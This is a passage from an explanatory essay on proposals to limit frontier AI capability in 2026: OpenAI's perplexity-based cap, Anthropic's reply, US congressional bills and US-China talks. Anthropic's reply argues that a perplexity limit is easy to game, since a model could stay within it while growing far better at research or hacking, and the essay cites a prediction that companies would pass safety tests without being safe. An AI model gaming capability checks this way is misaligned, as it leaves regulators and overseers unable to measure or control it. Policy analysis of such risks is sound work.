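Carlsmith also wants technical safety research to continue. So did Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez in 2022, who would have left about half of alignment researchers doing it. He sees restraint and research as dependent on each other, since without alignment research there would be little reason for a temporary delay and no way to decide when to end it.

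### Limits on capability from OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026 OpenAI itself proposed limits. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that Jakub Pachocki wanted AI companies to adopt a common limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal, which Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase.

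This is close to Grace's suggestion that companies agree in advance on what they would do in well-defined situations. It also fits Alexander's hope that friendly companies might one day slow down together. But the proposal itself, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and lists commercial competition and national interest among the considerations that should guide development. Altman and Brockman therefore reject an immediate slowdown, and their plan resembles the 2022 argument for saving delay until the end.

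A language model's perplexity on a text of *N* words is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

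Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with others, but doubted that perplexity was the right measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. It would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A company could keep its model's text prediction just within the limit and still make the model much better at research or hacking.

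John Wentworth predicted in 2022 that companies would learn to pass safety tests without becoming safe. Kaplan's objection is a specific case of this. A combination of measures would be harder to game, but companies would first have to agree on the combination, and METR has found that the most important abilities are getting harder to measure.

Even so, the dispute is narrower than those of 2022. Two of the three leading companies are now discussing how to measure a limit, whereas four years earlier many people in the AI safety community were afraid to suggest one to them. Neither has yet committed to stopping at any particular level.

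### Bills in Congress and talks with China

Members of the US Congress have drafted bills that could impose limits without waiting for the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, compared three proposals in December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None has become law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the proposal most relevant to the 2022 debate. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which meets even Miles Brundage's narrow definition of slowing AI. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, three times as long as the pause the open letter asked for.

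A second bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Borlaug had wanted a committee with the same power, but justified as a way to fight bias and protect public welfare. The new proposals address the danger from powerful AI directly, which suggests that Borlaug was too pessimistic about what politicians would be willing to discuss. It is still unknown whether politicians will pass such a law.

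The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China stressed keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders wanted people always to be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this.

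In 2022 Alexander said an agreement with China sounded extremely hard to reach, and Grace replied that people had given up on one without trying. The talks partly support Grace, since they show that both governments are willing to discuss control of AI at the highest level. But neither government has proposed that the two countries slow down together, an offer Grace thought China could make. The incident channel may be useful even without such an offer, because a country that hears about its rival's accidents can better judge how worried the rival ought to be.
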